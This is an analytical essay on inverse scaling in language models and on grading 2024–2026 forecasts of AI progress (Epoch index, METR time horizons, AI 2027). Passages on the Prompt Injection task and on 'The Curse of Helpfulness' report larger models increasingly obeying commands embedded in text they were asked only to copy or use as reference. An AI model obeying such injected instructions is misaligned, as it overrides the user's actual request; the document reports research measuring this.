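McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winning tasks by what they thought made larger models do worse. The first cause is a strong prior, where text the model has memorised overrides its instructions. The second is unwanted imitation of people's mistakes in the training text. In distractor tasks, such as NeQA, the model does an easier task that resembles the real one. In the last group, which includes hindsight neglect, the prompt contains correct but misleading examples.

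The table also gives two later results, for Google's PaLM models and OpenAI's GPT-4. A dash means that the organisers had no GPT-4 result.

| Proposed cause | Task | What the model had to do | PaLM, as size grew | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its errors | U-shape | – |
| Strong prior | Memo Trap | End a famous quotation with a different word | U-shape | Below chance |
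| Strong prior | Redefine | Use a new meaning for a symbol, such as π = 462 | Worse | – |
| Strong prior | Prompt Injection | Copy a sentence without obeying a command in it | Worse | – |
| Unwanted imitation | Modus Tollens | Accept a valid argument that people often reject | U-shape | Near perfect |
| Distractor | Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern on request | Worse | Mixed |
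| Distractor | NeQA | Answer a question containing "not" | U-shape | – |
| Distractor | Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | U-shape | – |
| Distractor | Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that adds new information | Worse | Good |
| Misleading examples | Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | U-shape | About 100% |
| Misleading examples | Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after examples that mostly share one answer | Better | Near perfect |

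### A larger model reverses the trend

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested four PaLM models on the eleven winning tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and Google had used about five times as much computation to train it as was used for any model in the contest. Performance kept falling with size on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. A forecaster who had extended the existing trends would have got the direction right on only 4 of the 11.

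Most of the recoveries were partial. On Resisting Correction, Memo Trap, NeQA and Modus Tollens, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest. McKenzie and colleagues questioned whether the first three should count as U-shaped. They agreed that the U-shape was strong on the other two tasks, Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs.

Changing the prompt made as much difference as making the model larger. When Wei and colleagues put one solved example before each question, performance became U-shaped on three of the four tasks where it had declined with size, and flat on the fourth, Redefine. When the examples also showed the reasoning step by step, performance rose with size on Into the Unknown, Pattern Match Suppression, NeQA and Redefine, although on Redefine this was mostly because the smaller models got worse. With these step-by-step examples, models of every size scored nearly 100%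 on Modus Tollens.

The sharpest reversal was on hindsight neglect, where accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, and then GPT-4 scored 100%. Size may not fully explain the improvement, because McKenzie and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-4 belonged in the same series as the earlier models. On Memo Trap, however, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model.

The opposite reversal occurred on Prompt Injection, where models improved until about 10²¹ training operations and then got worse. This is probably because small models learned to copy a sentence as the prompt asked, while larger ones began to obey a command inside it. Someone who had looked only at the smaller models would have predicted continued improvement.

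### Were the falls real?

Critics argued that the contest had selected for tasks on which performance was about to improve. A task could win only if performance was still falling at the largest model sizes available in 2022. If most such declines eventually reverse, but at different sizes, the contest would exclude tasks on which performance had already recovered, and performance on many of the winning tasks would recover with somewhat larger models.

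The organisers' checks address part of this objection. Models from several developers got worse on the same tasks, so the declines were not specific to GPT-3. People found the questions easy, so bad answer keys were not the cause either. But the unreleased models extended the trends only slightly. The one with the most training computation had used about 1.8 times as much as the largest public models, and PaLM later used about 4.5 times as much as that unreleased model. BIG-Bench is a better guide to how common inverse scaling was, because researchers had not chosen its 204 tasks to find it. It contained 12 cases, or about 6%, according to *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026).

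The first version of Wei and colleagues' paper reported that three of the four first-round winning tasks had become U-shaped. One of the organisers objected that the paper had used different prompts. Some included a solved example that the original lacked, which was probably a huge hint, and another had fewer of the misleading examples that had caused the fall. Wei and colleagues reran the tests with the exact prompts and found that two of the four tasks were U-shaped, not three. The later result for all eleven tasks also uses the original prompts. The organiser was right about the hint, since adding a single example changed the trend on all four tasks that were still declining.

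After the rerun, the same organiser accepted the method and said the result was at least somewhat surprising, given how consistent the falls had been. This is useful evidence of what a well-informed researcher expected, but it was given afterwards and without a probability. One critic offered even odds that performance on NeQA would recover with scale alone within two years, and 4 to 1 that it would with ordinary fine-tuning as well. The critic argued that most people can do these tasks, so larger models should learn to do them too. This rule of thumb would have predicted PaLM's direction better than extending the curves. However, it is little help in predicting timing, and PaLM's slight upturn on NeQA left it near chance.

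McKenzie and colleagues thought the proposed causes might help predict which declines in performance would reverse. They expected a capable enough model to eventually do the real task instead of the distractor, and to follow the instructions instead of a misleading pattern. They found declines caused by strong priors and unwanted imitation harder to predict, and thought performance on prompt injection would probably keep getting worse. The two strong recoveries, and the one task on which PaLM improved throughout, were all in the two groups they expected to recover. But they already had the PaLM results when they wrote this, and two of the four distractor tasks were still getting worse.

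My reading is that the falls were real for those models and prompts, and that selection made them a poor guide to larger models.

### Opposite curves on easy and hard questions

A flat average can also hide a U-shape. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, studied tasks on which accuracy barely changes over a wide range of model sizes and then rises steeply. They ran 56 models on MMLU, split its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty, and did a similar analysis of five BIG-Bench tasks.

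Accuracy treats a near miss and a confident mistake alike, so Wu and Lo instead used −(p − 1)², where p is the probability the model gives to the correct option. An even guess among four options scores −0.56. One hard physics question asks in which direction heat "doesn't" flow. Small models gave the correct option a probability of only 18% on average, a score of −0.67. They gave more weight to an option that would have been right without the negation, the same mistake as in NeQA.

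On hard questions, performance fell and then rose as models grew. On easy ones, it rose, dipped and then rose again. These invented scores show how the two patterns can cancel out:

| Model, by size | Easy questions (%) | Hard questions (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| 2 | 70 | 20 | 45 |
| 3 | 64 | 26 | 45 |
| 4 | 80 | 50 | 65 |

The average score shows no sign of the jump beforehand, but scores on the hard questions have already started to rise by the third model. Wu and Lo suggest that distractors explain the trend on the hard questions, and that double descent explains the trend on the easy ones. Double descent is a known pattern in which models first overfit their training data as they grow and then improve again. They did not test either explanation directly.

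The Slice-and-Sandwich forecasting method uses only models below the size at which accuracy starts to rise sharply. It sorts the questions into three groups by difficulty and fits one curve to the easiest group and another to the hardest. It extends both curves to larger models and averages them, since overall performance should lie between the two. It then converts the averaged score into accuracy, using the relationship between that score and accuracy among the smaller models. On MMLU, an arithmetic task and a set of questions about Persian, this predicted the rise in accuracy better than fitting a single S-curve to overall accuracy.

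The idea is promising, but Wu and Lo had advantages a real forecaster would lack. They picked the take-off point by hand after seeing where accuracy rose, so the method did not have to find the date of the upturn. They also chose a quadratic curve for hard questions and a fifth-degree polynomial for easy ones because they had already seen the patterns, and fifth-degree curves can swing wildly outside the data. Some of the upturn may also come from ranking the questions' difficulty by the smaller models' scores. The hardest group will include questions on which those models did unusually badly by chance, and any new model will tend to do better on them. A fair test would require publishing the prediction before anyone had trained the larger models.

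### Performance that falls with longer reasoning

By 2025, developers were also improving models by letting them reason for longer before answering. For *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues built tasks on which longer reasoning made answers worse. One set asks the model to count two objects but adds irrelevant numbers. In one example, a user has a board game and a video game, there is a 13% chance that they are imported, and a friend doubts that there are more than 38 games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 2 without reasoning, but with a large reasoning budget it multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26.

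On this set, Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. OpenAI's o3 was much more stable, and it improved with longer reasoning on a version with irrelevant computer code. DeepSeek's R1 had the largest drop, from 70% to 30%, on questions with five distractions. That figure comes from sampling five answers to each question and comparing the longest with the shortest. A model may write more because it is already confused, so this comparison is weaker evidence that length causes errors than the experiments in which Gema and colleagues set the reasoning budget themselves. R1 showed no such pattern in those experiments.

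Gema and colleagues also ran nine of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks on o3, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Longer reasoning mostly helped or made no difference, though Sonnet 4 did worse on Memo Trap when it reasoned than when it did not. All three models scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were near perfect on hindsight neglect and Repetitive Algebra. The test varied reasoning length rather than model size, but it shows that by 2025 leading models had largely mastered several tasks on which larger models had once done worse than smaller ones.

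The selection objection also applies here, because Gema and colleagues designed their main tasks to produce falls in performance and found none on standard arithmetic tests. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) added distracting material to existing benchmarks. Longer answers were worse on some of the original benchmarks and better on others, but they were worse on every benchmark and for every model once the distracting material was added. However, this study also compared long and short answers to the same question.

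In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) interrupted open image-and-text models after each reasoning step, made them answer, and noted when the first correct answer appeared. On a set of visual mathematics problems, MM-Eureka scored 38.6% with no reasoning and 48.2% with its normal reasoning. It would have scored 59.5% if it had always stopped at its first correct answer. Reasoning therefore helped overall, although on about 11% of the problems the model reached a correct answer and then went on to give a wrong one.

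The 59.5% is an upper limit, since nobody can stop a model at the right moment without knowing the answer. Lucky guesses also inflate it. A model that made a new random guess at each of ten points on a four-option question would be right at least once 94% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should matter most on multiple-choice questions. But models lost a correct answer on only 11% of those, compared with 24% of questions with free-form answers. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, though it could still account for part of the gap.

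### Do newer models still show it?

Larger models still do worse on some tasks. *Brevity Constraints* found this on 7.7% of the problems in ordinary benchmarks and traced it to overthinking, which a change of prompt could reverse. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) found 13 kinds of questions about images, including jigsaws and spotting forgeries, on which a larger model did worse than a smaller one in at least three of four model families. With so many comparisons, some reversals will happen by chance, but chance is less likely to produce the same one in several families. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reported that more capable models make worse forecasts of some fast-growing quantities.

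The organisers' expectation about prompt injection also has some support. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested whether models ignore stray instructions in a text given to them as reference material. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family of open models, larger models did worse when they answered without reasoning. Reasoning made the small and medium-sized models do worse, and helped only some of the larger ones.

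The most recent tests of reasoning length use the effort settings that developers now provide. More effort usually helps. Claude Opus 5 scored 35.0% at low effort and 50.6% at maximum on the 180 tasks of *Mine Odyssey* (2026). In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), which tests how models interpret words such as "this" and "here", GPT-5.2 scored 16% without reasoning and 94% at its highest setting. But in the same test, Claude Opus 4.6 did worse at its highest setting than at the one below it, and two Gemini models lost accuracy when effort increased.

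Some apparent reversals are probably noise or a result of the test's limits. *Bench the Weights* (2026) gave AI agents 25 minutes to repair faulty neural networks. On nine problems, Gemini 4 Neon scored 37% at medium effort and 25% at the highest, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 12% at low effort to 24% at the highest. The time limit may penalise long thinking, and two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 at the same setting differed by 10 points. On all 42 problems, Neon still averaged higher at medium effort but fully solved slightly more problems at the highest. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) likewise found that agents often fail at high effort on tasks they solved at low effort, even when their total score improves. It also found that random variation between runs can produce such losses.

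*CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, gives clearer evidence because it compared ten models on the same tasks at low and high effort. At high effort, four models improved significantly, by 2 to 7 points, and five showed no clear change. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell by 10.5 points. It failed 63 tasks that it had solved at low effort and solved no new ones, which is too lopsided to be chance. The next two versions, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, each scored almost the same at both settings.

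## Forecasts of a stall and forecasts of acceleration, 2024 to 2026

In late 2024, an argument began over whether AI progress as a whole was about to stall. Within months, other forecasters were predicting a sharp acceleration. Enough time has passed to grade many of these claims, mainly against the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons, which both cover the whole period.

### The case for a plateau

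The argument started with reports about pretraining, the stage in which a developer trains a model to predict the next word in a large body of text. For years, developers had improved models mainly by scaling up this stage. On 9 November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Within days, Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had long championed scaling, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining had levelled off and that researchers needed to find the next thing to scale.

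Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, made a milder forecast at a conference that December. He thought progress would be harder in 2025 because the easy gains were gone, but he did not expect it to stall.

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

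OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people found it disappointing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. Cal Newport, a computer scientist writing in The New Yorker, asked in a headline what would happen if AI did not get much better than it already was. These judgments about a trend came without numbers or deadlines.

A commenter on the online forum LessWrong made a more checkable claim in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread started by tdo (2025). METR had just measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for a 50% success rate and 25 minutes for 80%. The commenter expected GPT-5 to be the biggest release of the year and could not see any model reaching eight times GPT-5's 80% horizon in 2025.

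These claims need different tests. The Orion reports were about one method, and they could be right even if developers made progress another way. The AAAI respondents gave an opinion about where current methods would eventually lead, which a few years of rising scores can neither prove nor refute. Only the claim that capabilities would stop or nearly stop rising can be checked directly against benchmarks.

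### The Epoch index since 2023

The table gives selected record scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026.

| Released | Model | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 |
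| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

The record score plateaued before most of the forecasts of a plateau appeared. It rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4, though the true gain may have been larger because the early scores are imprecise (GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 121 to 130). By November 2024, when the reports about Orion appeared, the record had already risen by another 10 points. OpenAI's o1 added 6 more about five weeks later.

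The o1 models were the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The training relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is rewarded for the correct ones. This training gave researchers the kind of new thing to scale that Sutskever had said they needed, and o1-mini was already on sale when he said it.

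GPT-5 was an ordinary step in this series. It scored 150.0, and the trend line that Epoch AI later fitted to the record-setting reasoning models is at about 150.1 on GPT-5's release date. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4, but OpenAI had already released models that covered 21 of those points, so people who had been using o3 saw only a small improvement. The record then rose by only 0.3 points until mid-November 2025, so for three months people who expected a plateau seemed to be right.

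Pichai's forecast is harder to grade. The record rose 16.5 points in 2024 and 12.4 in 2025, so progress slowed slightly. But the difference is well within the error of the early scores, and it exists because o1 came out in December 2024. Progress in both years was fast compared with 2023.

### Locating the break

To find out when progress sped up, Epoch AI took the 17 models that had set a record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted a line with one bend:

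score = a + bt + c × max(0, t − t₀).

The slope is b before the date t₀ and b + c after it. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for t₀ and kept the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more adjustable parameters. Epoch AI therefore compared the two using the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and gives better models lower scores. The straight line scored 48.8 and the bent line 43.6, which makes the bent line about 13 times better supported (e^((48.8 − 43.6)/2)). Under a stricter criterion, the ratio was 5.7. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 records 2,000 times, the bent line scored better 90% of the time on the first criterion and about 80% on the second.

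The size and date of the change are less certain. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1. The interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so it ends before the first reasoning models came out. One likely explanation is that o1-mini scored about 4 points above the trend for other models in September 2024, and a line without a gap can only reach that height by steepening earlier. METR's time horizons also accelerated, but the change was smaller (40%) and later (October 2024).

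Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a test closer to real forecasting. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, checked how well each predicted the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process. On three of four measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate remained uncertain.

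The fourth measure, based on the set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on training for those conditions. But it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warned that progress on other kinds of task might not have sped up as much.

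Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their method could detect an acceleration as it happened. With realistic noise, it detected a doubling of speed within two to three months, but it also gave a false alarm in 38% of simulations that contained no acceleration. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm should therefore raise the odds of one by a factor of only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Someone who had thought acceleration 20% likely should move to about 40%. On the real data, the method found a speed-up of 1.95 times, just below the twofold threshold they had set for an alarm.

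Extending the trend would have worked fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line through the record-setting models up to September 2024 slightly underestimated the next year's progress. They chose that date as the worst case for the method because reasoning models were just appearing. A forecast of a plateau would have done much worse.

In September 2026, Epoch AI put the trend for record-setting reasoning models at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier models and for later models without reasoning. Extending the reasoning-model trend gave a forecast of 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. The November *Epoch Brief*, the group's newsletter, reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at the top of that interval. The score might reflect a further acceleration, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a change to the index's statistical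 method on 4 November, so scores from before and after that date may not be fully comparable.

### Time horizons

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. METR was fairly confident only that this length doubled between one and four times a year. METR added that using only the data from 2024 and 2025, which it said might be the better guide, would bring forward the date at which AI could complete month-long tasks by about two and a half years.

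The table shows how the estimates have changed. The middle two are from ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and the last is from Kinniment and colleagues.

| Published | Period covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| August 2025 | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| August 2025 | January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
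| November 2026 | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The horizon was about one hour in March 2025. Doubling every seven months would have brought it to about 7 hours by November 2026, and doubling every four months would have brought it to 32 hours. Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours, about two-thirds of a working week, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR had expected AI to manage a wide range of week-long tasks within two to four years of March 2025 if the long-run trend held. The measured horizon is on course to reach a week near the start of that period.

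Even large errors in the horizons themselves shift such dates relatively little. A tenfold error equals log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doublings. If horizons double every seven months, that error moves a date by about two years, which is the figure METR gave. If they double every 3.6 months, it moves the date by about one year.

An error that grows with task length is more serious, since it would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not rule one out. If METR gave the hardest tasks to the strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are. METR's estimates of recent models' horizons would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the reported one. METR's treatment of tasks that people failed has a smaller effect. Counting the failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, or about half a doubling.

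The choice of tasks may explain part of the acceleration in 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview had a horizon of 22 minutes in September 2024, within the range of 2 to 30 minutes where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are not much harder. But o3 had reached 91 minutes by April 2025, and the fast growth since then has been in the range where longer tasks are harder.

The new estimate applies mainly to tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks as well, but a doubling time measured on software doesn't show how fast models are improving on those tasks.

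### Which plateau claims still stand

The Orion reports were largely right about Orion. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it scored 137.6 on the Epoch index, 5 points below o1, which had come out two months earlier. A year later, Lifland and Kokotajlo, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project, still thought that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run, though they were very unsure because companies reveal so little. The absence of such a run is what one would expect if larger pretraining runs had stopped being worth the money.

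But GPT-4.5 was about 2 points above the trend for models without reasoning, which kept gaining about 6 points a year. If returns were shrinking, they were shrinking per extra dollar or unit of computation, which the index does not measure. People who concluded from the reports that AI progress was slowing were generalizing to all methods from evidence about one.

The AAAI respondents may still be right, but their claim is hard to grade because it depends on what counts as a current approach. If training models to reason is a new approach, the progress since 2024 supports the view that scaling the old methods was not enough. If it is another form of scaling, the progress counts slightly against their claim.

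The claim that capabilities would stop rising was wrong. The forum commenter who doubted that any model would reach eight times GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes, in 2025 was right. But the 80% horizon came close to that level in April 2026, when it reached three hours, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

The gap between the sceptics' expectations and events was largest in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted dramatic progress in the field, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". According to Todd, AI appears to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, in September 2026. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

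### The AI 2027 scenario

Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Ryan Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that developers' heavy spending on reinforcement learning would produce very rapid gains in 2025, perhaps a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster, and had included no very large jumps. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, about six months later than those arguments had suggested.

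The best-known forecast of this kind is AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over all coding work early in 2027 and companies develop superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything, by the end of that year. The project included many numbers so that readers could check the forecast.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each quantitative prediction, they estimated how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario, so 100% means exactly on pace and 50% means half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion in about two months in the scenario but took about six months in reality, roughly a third of the predicted pace.

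By February 2026, overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions into categories before averaging, which gave between 58% and 66%. Treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse guide. In July they added that the pace was about 75% based on newer data.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, were well behind the scenario's predictions, as was the estimated speed-up that AI was giving to AI research. The speed-up was behind mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of where it stood at the start. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion, and growth in computing power was mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the scenario's descriptions accurate, including a prediction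 that personal-assistant agents would appear in mid-2025 and struggle to find users.

The grade for time horizons depended on whether progress was compared with Lifland and Kokotajlo's model or with a graph they had shared of the 80% horizon, on which one curve was drawn incorrectly and did not match the model. Progress was 66% as fast as that curve predicted, but 104% as fast as a central run of the model predicted. The LessWrong commenter who took GPT-5 as strong evidence against the scenario in August 2025 was apparently reading the faulty graph, on which the horizon reached four hours by the end of the year. The evidence against that graph was strong, even though the model's own forecast was close to the actual pace.

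A slower pace delays later events more than early ones. An event that the scenario placed two years after publication would arrive after 37 months at 65% of the scenario's pace, 32 months at 75% and 27 months at 90%. Using the 65% figure, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. They then moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

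Todd gave a range of 70% to 90% in October 2026, citing a later update from the AI Futures Project, and called AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Its revenue numbers had become too low. It projected that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by then. Todd noted that the scenario described the outcome its writers thought most likely, which came earlier than their median forecasts. Such a scenario should predict events too early more often than not, so 65% to 90% is a reasonable result. The grades all start from the writers' own assessment, which is a reason for some caution.

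By November 2026, AI's acceleration of AI research, which had been behind the AI 2027 scenario, seemed to be ahead of it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to that summary, capabilities had been advancing since October 2025 at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz puts that several months ahead of AI 2027.

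Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. The public scores on the Epoch index are at least consistent with it. Anthropic's best score rose 7 points in the six months to November 2025 and 12.5 points in the next six and a half months. About a quarter of the second gain was catching up, since Anthropic started that period 3 points behind the record and ended it holding the record.

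Later that month, a critic, Naam (2026), reached nearly the opposite verdict in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compared the forecasts with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons implied by benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario were more than 110 times as long.

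If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, it would amount to five doublings, or a delay of about a year and a half at the current rate, and would not change the direction of the trend. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks implied. A widening gap would be a serious problem for anyone extrapolating from benchmarks to real work. But four months is a short period, and the benchmark horizons in the comparison are estimated from index scores, which adds error.

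### Company leaders

The heads of AI companies have made some of the boldest forecasts, and most of those with early deadlines did not come true. In March 2024 Elon Musk of xAI said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In January 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and noticeably change what companies produce. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

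AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks all three as missed. By September 2026, the website had settled five forecasts and counted one as correct, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. This record is weak evidence about company leaders' forecasts in general, because five is a small sample and the site selects the highest-profile predictions. The site also uses two AI models to check its verdicts.

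Its method treats a forecast that came true a few months late the same as one that was completely wrong. The fourth miss was a 2016 prediction by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should therefore stop training them. The AI Forecast Ledger graded it on the number of American radiologists, which rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. This increase shows that the advice was bad, but it doesn't directly test how well AI reads scans.

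Whether Altman's forecast came true also depends on which agents one counts. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that general-purpose assistants struggled to attract users in 2025, but by September Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year. Altman wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce, so the forecast is hard to score as right or wrong.

Todd found that the leaders had been only a little too optimistic about timing. Anyone who assumed that whatever they expected in six months would take six to 18 months would have done quite well. That equates to progress at 33% to 100% of the predicted pace, a range that includes all the overall grades for AI 2027. This is a rule of thumb, and Todd did not derive it from a complete list of the leaders' forecasts. It also fits some claims much better than others. Musk's forecast for the end of 2025, for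 example, would still have been wrong with a few extra months.

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress, as did AI experts to a smaller degree. Todd also underestimated it, even though he argued in March 2025 that general AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last or whether progress would return to its older rate. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the two, but progress stayed on the faster trend.

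## One-year forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, amid debate about whether AI progress had stalled, the website AI Digest and members of the AI Futures Project opened a survey about the state of AI a year later. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The organisers recruited them through Twitter, a mailing list and personal networks. AI Digest (2025) adds that well-known researchers, including Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, shared their own forecasts, which may have drawn in some of their followers.

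The respondents were not typical of AI researchers. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence") by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters gave such machines a more than 10% chance of leading to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Their results show how well people who already expected fast progress could forecast AI progress over one year.

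### Five benchmarks

RE-Bench is METR's set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 means matching an expert's reference solution. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must resolve 500 real issues in public Python projects. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking contests. OSWorld tests models on everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath consists of several hundred very hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check.

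| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of gain predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

The last column shows the median respondent's predicted gain divided by the actual gain. By the same measure, the 2021 Hypermind crowd predicted only 13% of the first year's gain on MATH. The 2025 respondents correctly expected very fast progress on all five tests.

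Some of the outcomes are rough. The RE-Bench result is Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thought that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, so scores from different months are hard to compare. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%, both above the forecast.

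On each benchmark question, more than a third of respondents also gave an 80% interval. Between 70% and 87% of these intervals contained the result, depending on the benchmark. Respondents were about as uncertain as they should have been, although five related questions from one year can't establish that they are well calibrated in general.

### How o3 moved the starting line

About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath, up from the previous record of 2%. Among people who responded before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was below 24%, so o3 had passed it before 2025 began. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 forecasters responded before the announcement and 275 after it.

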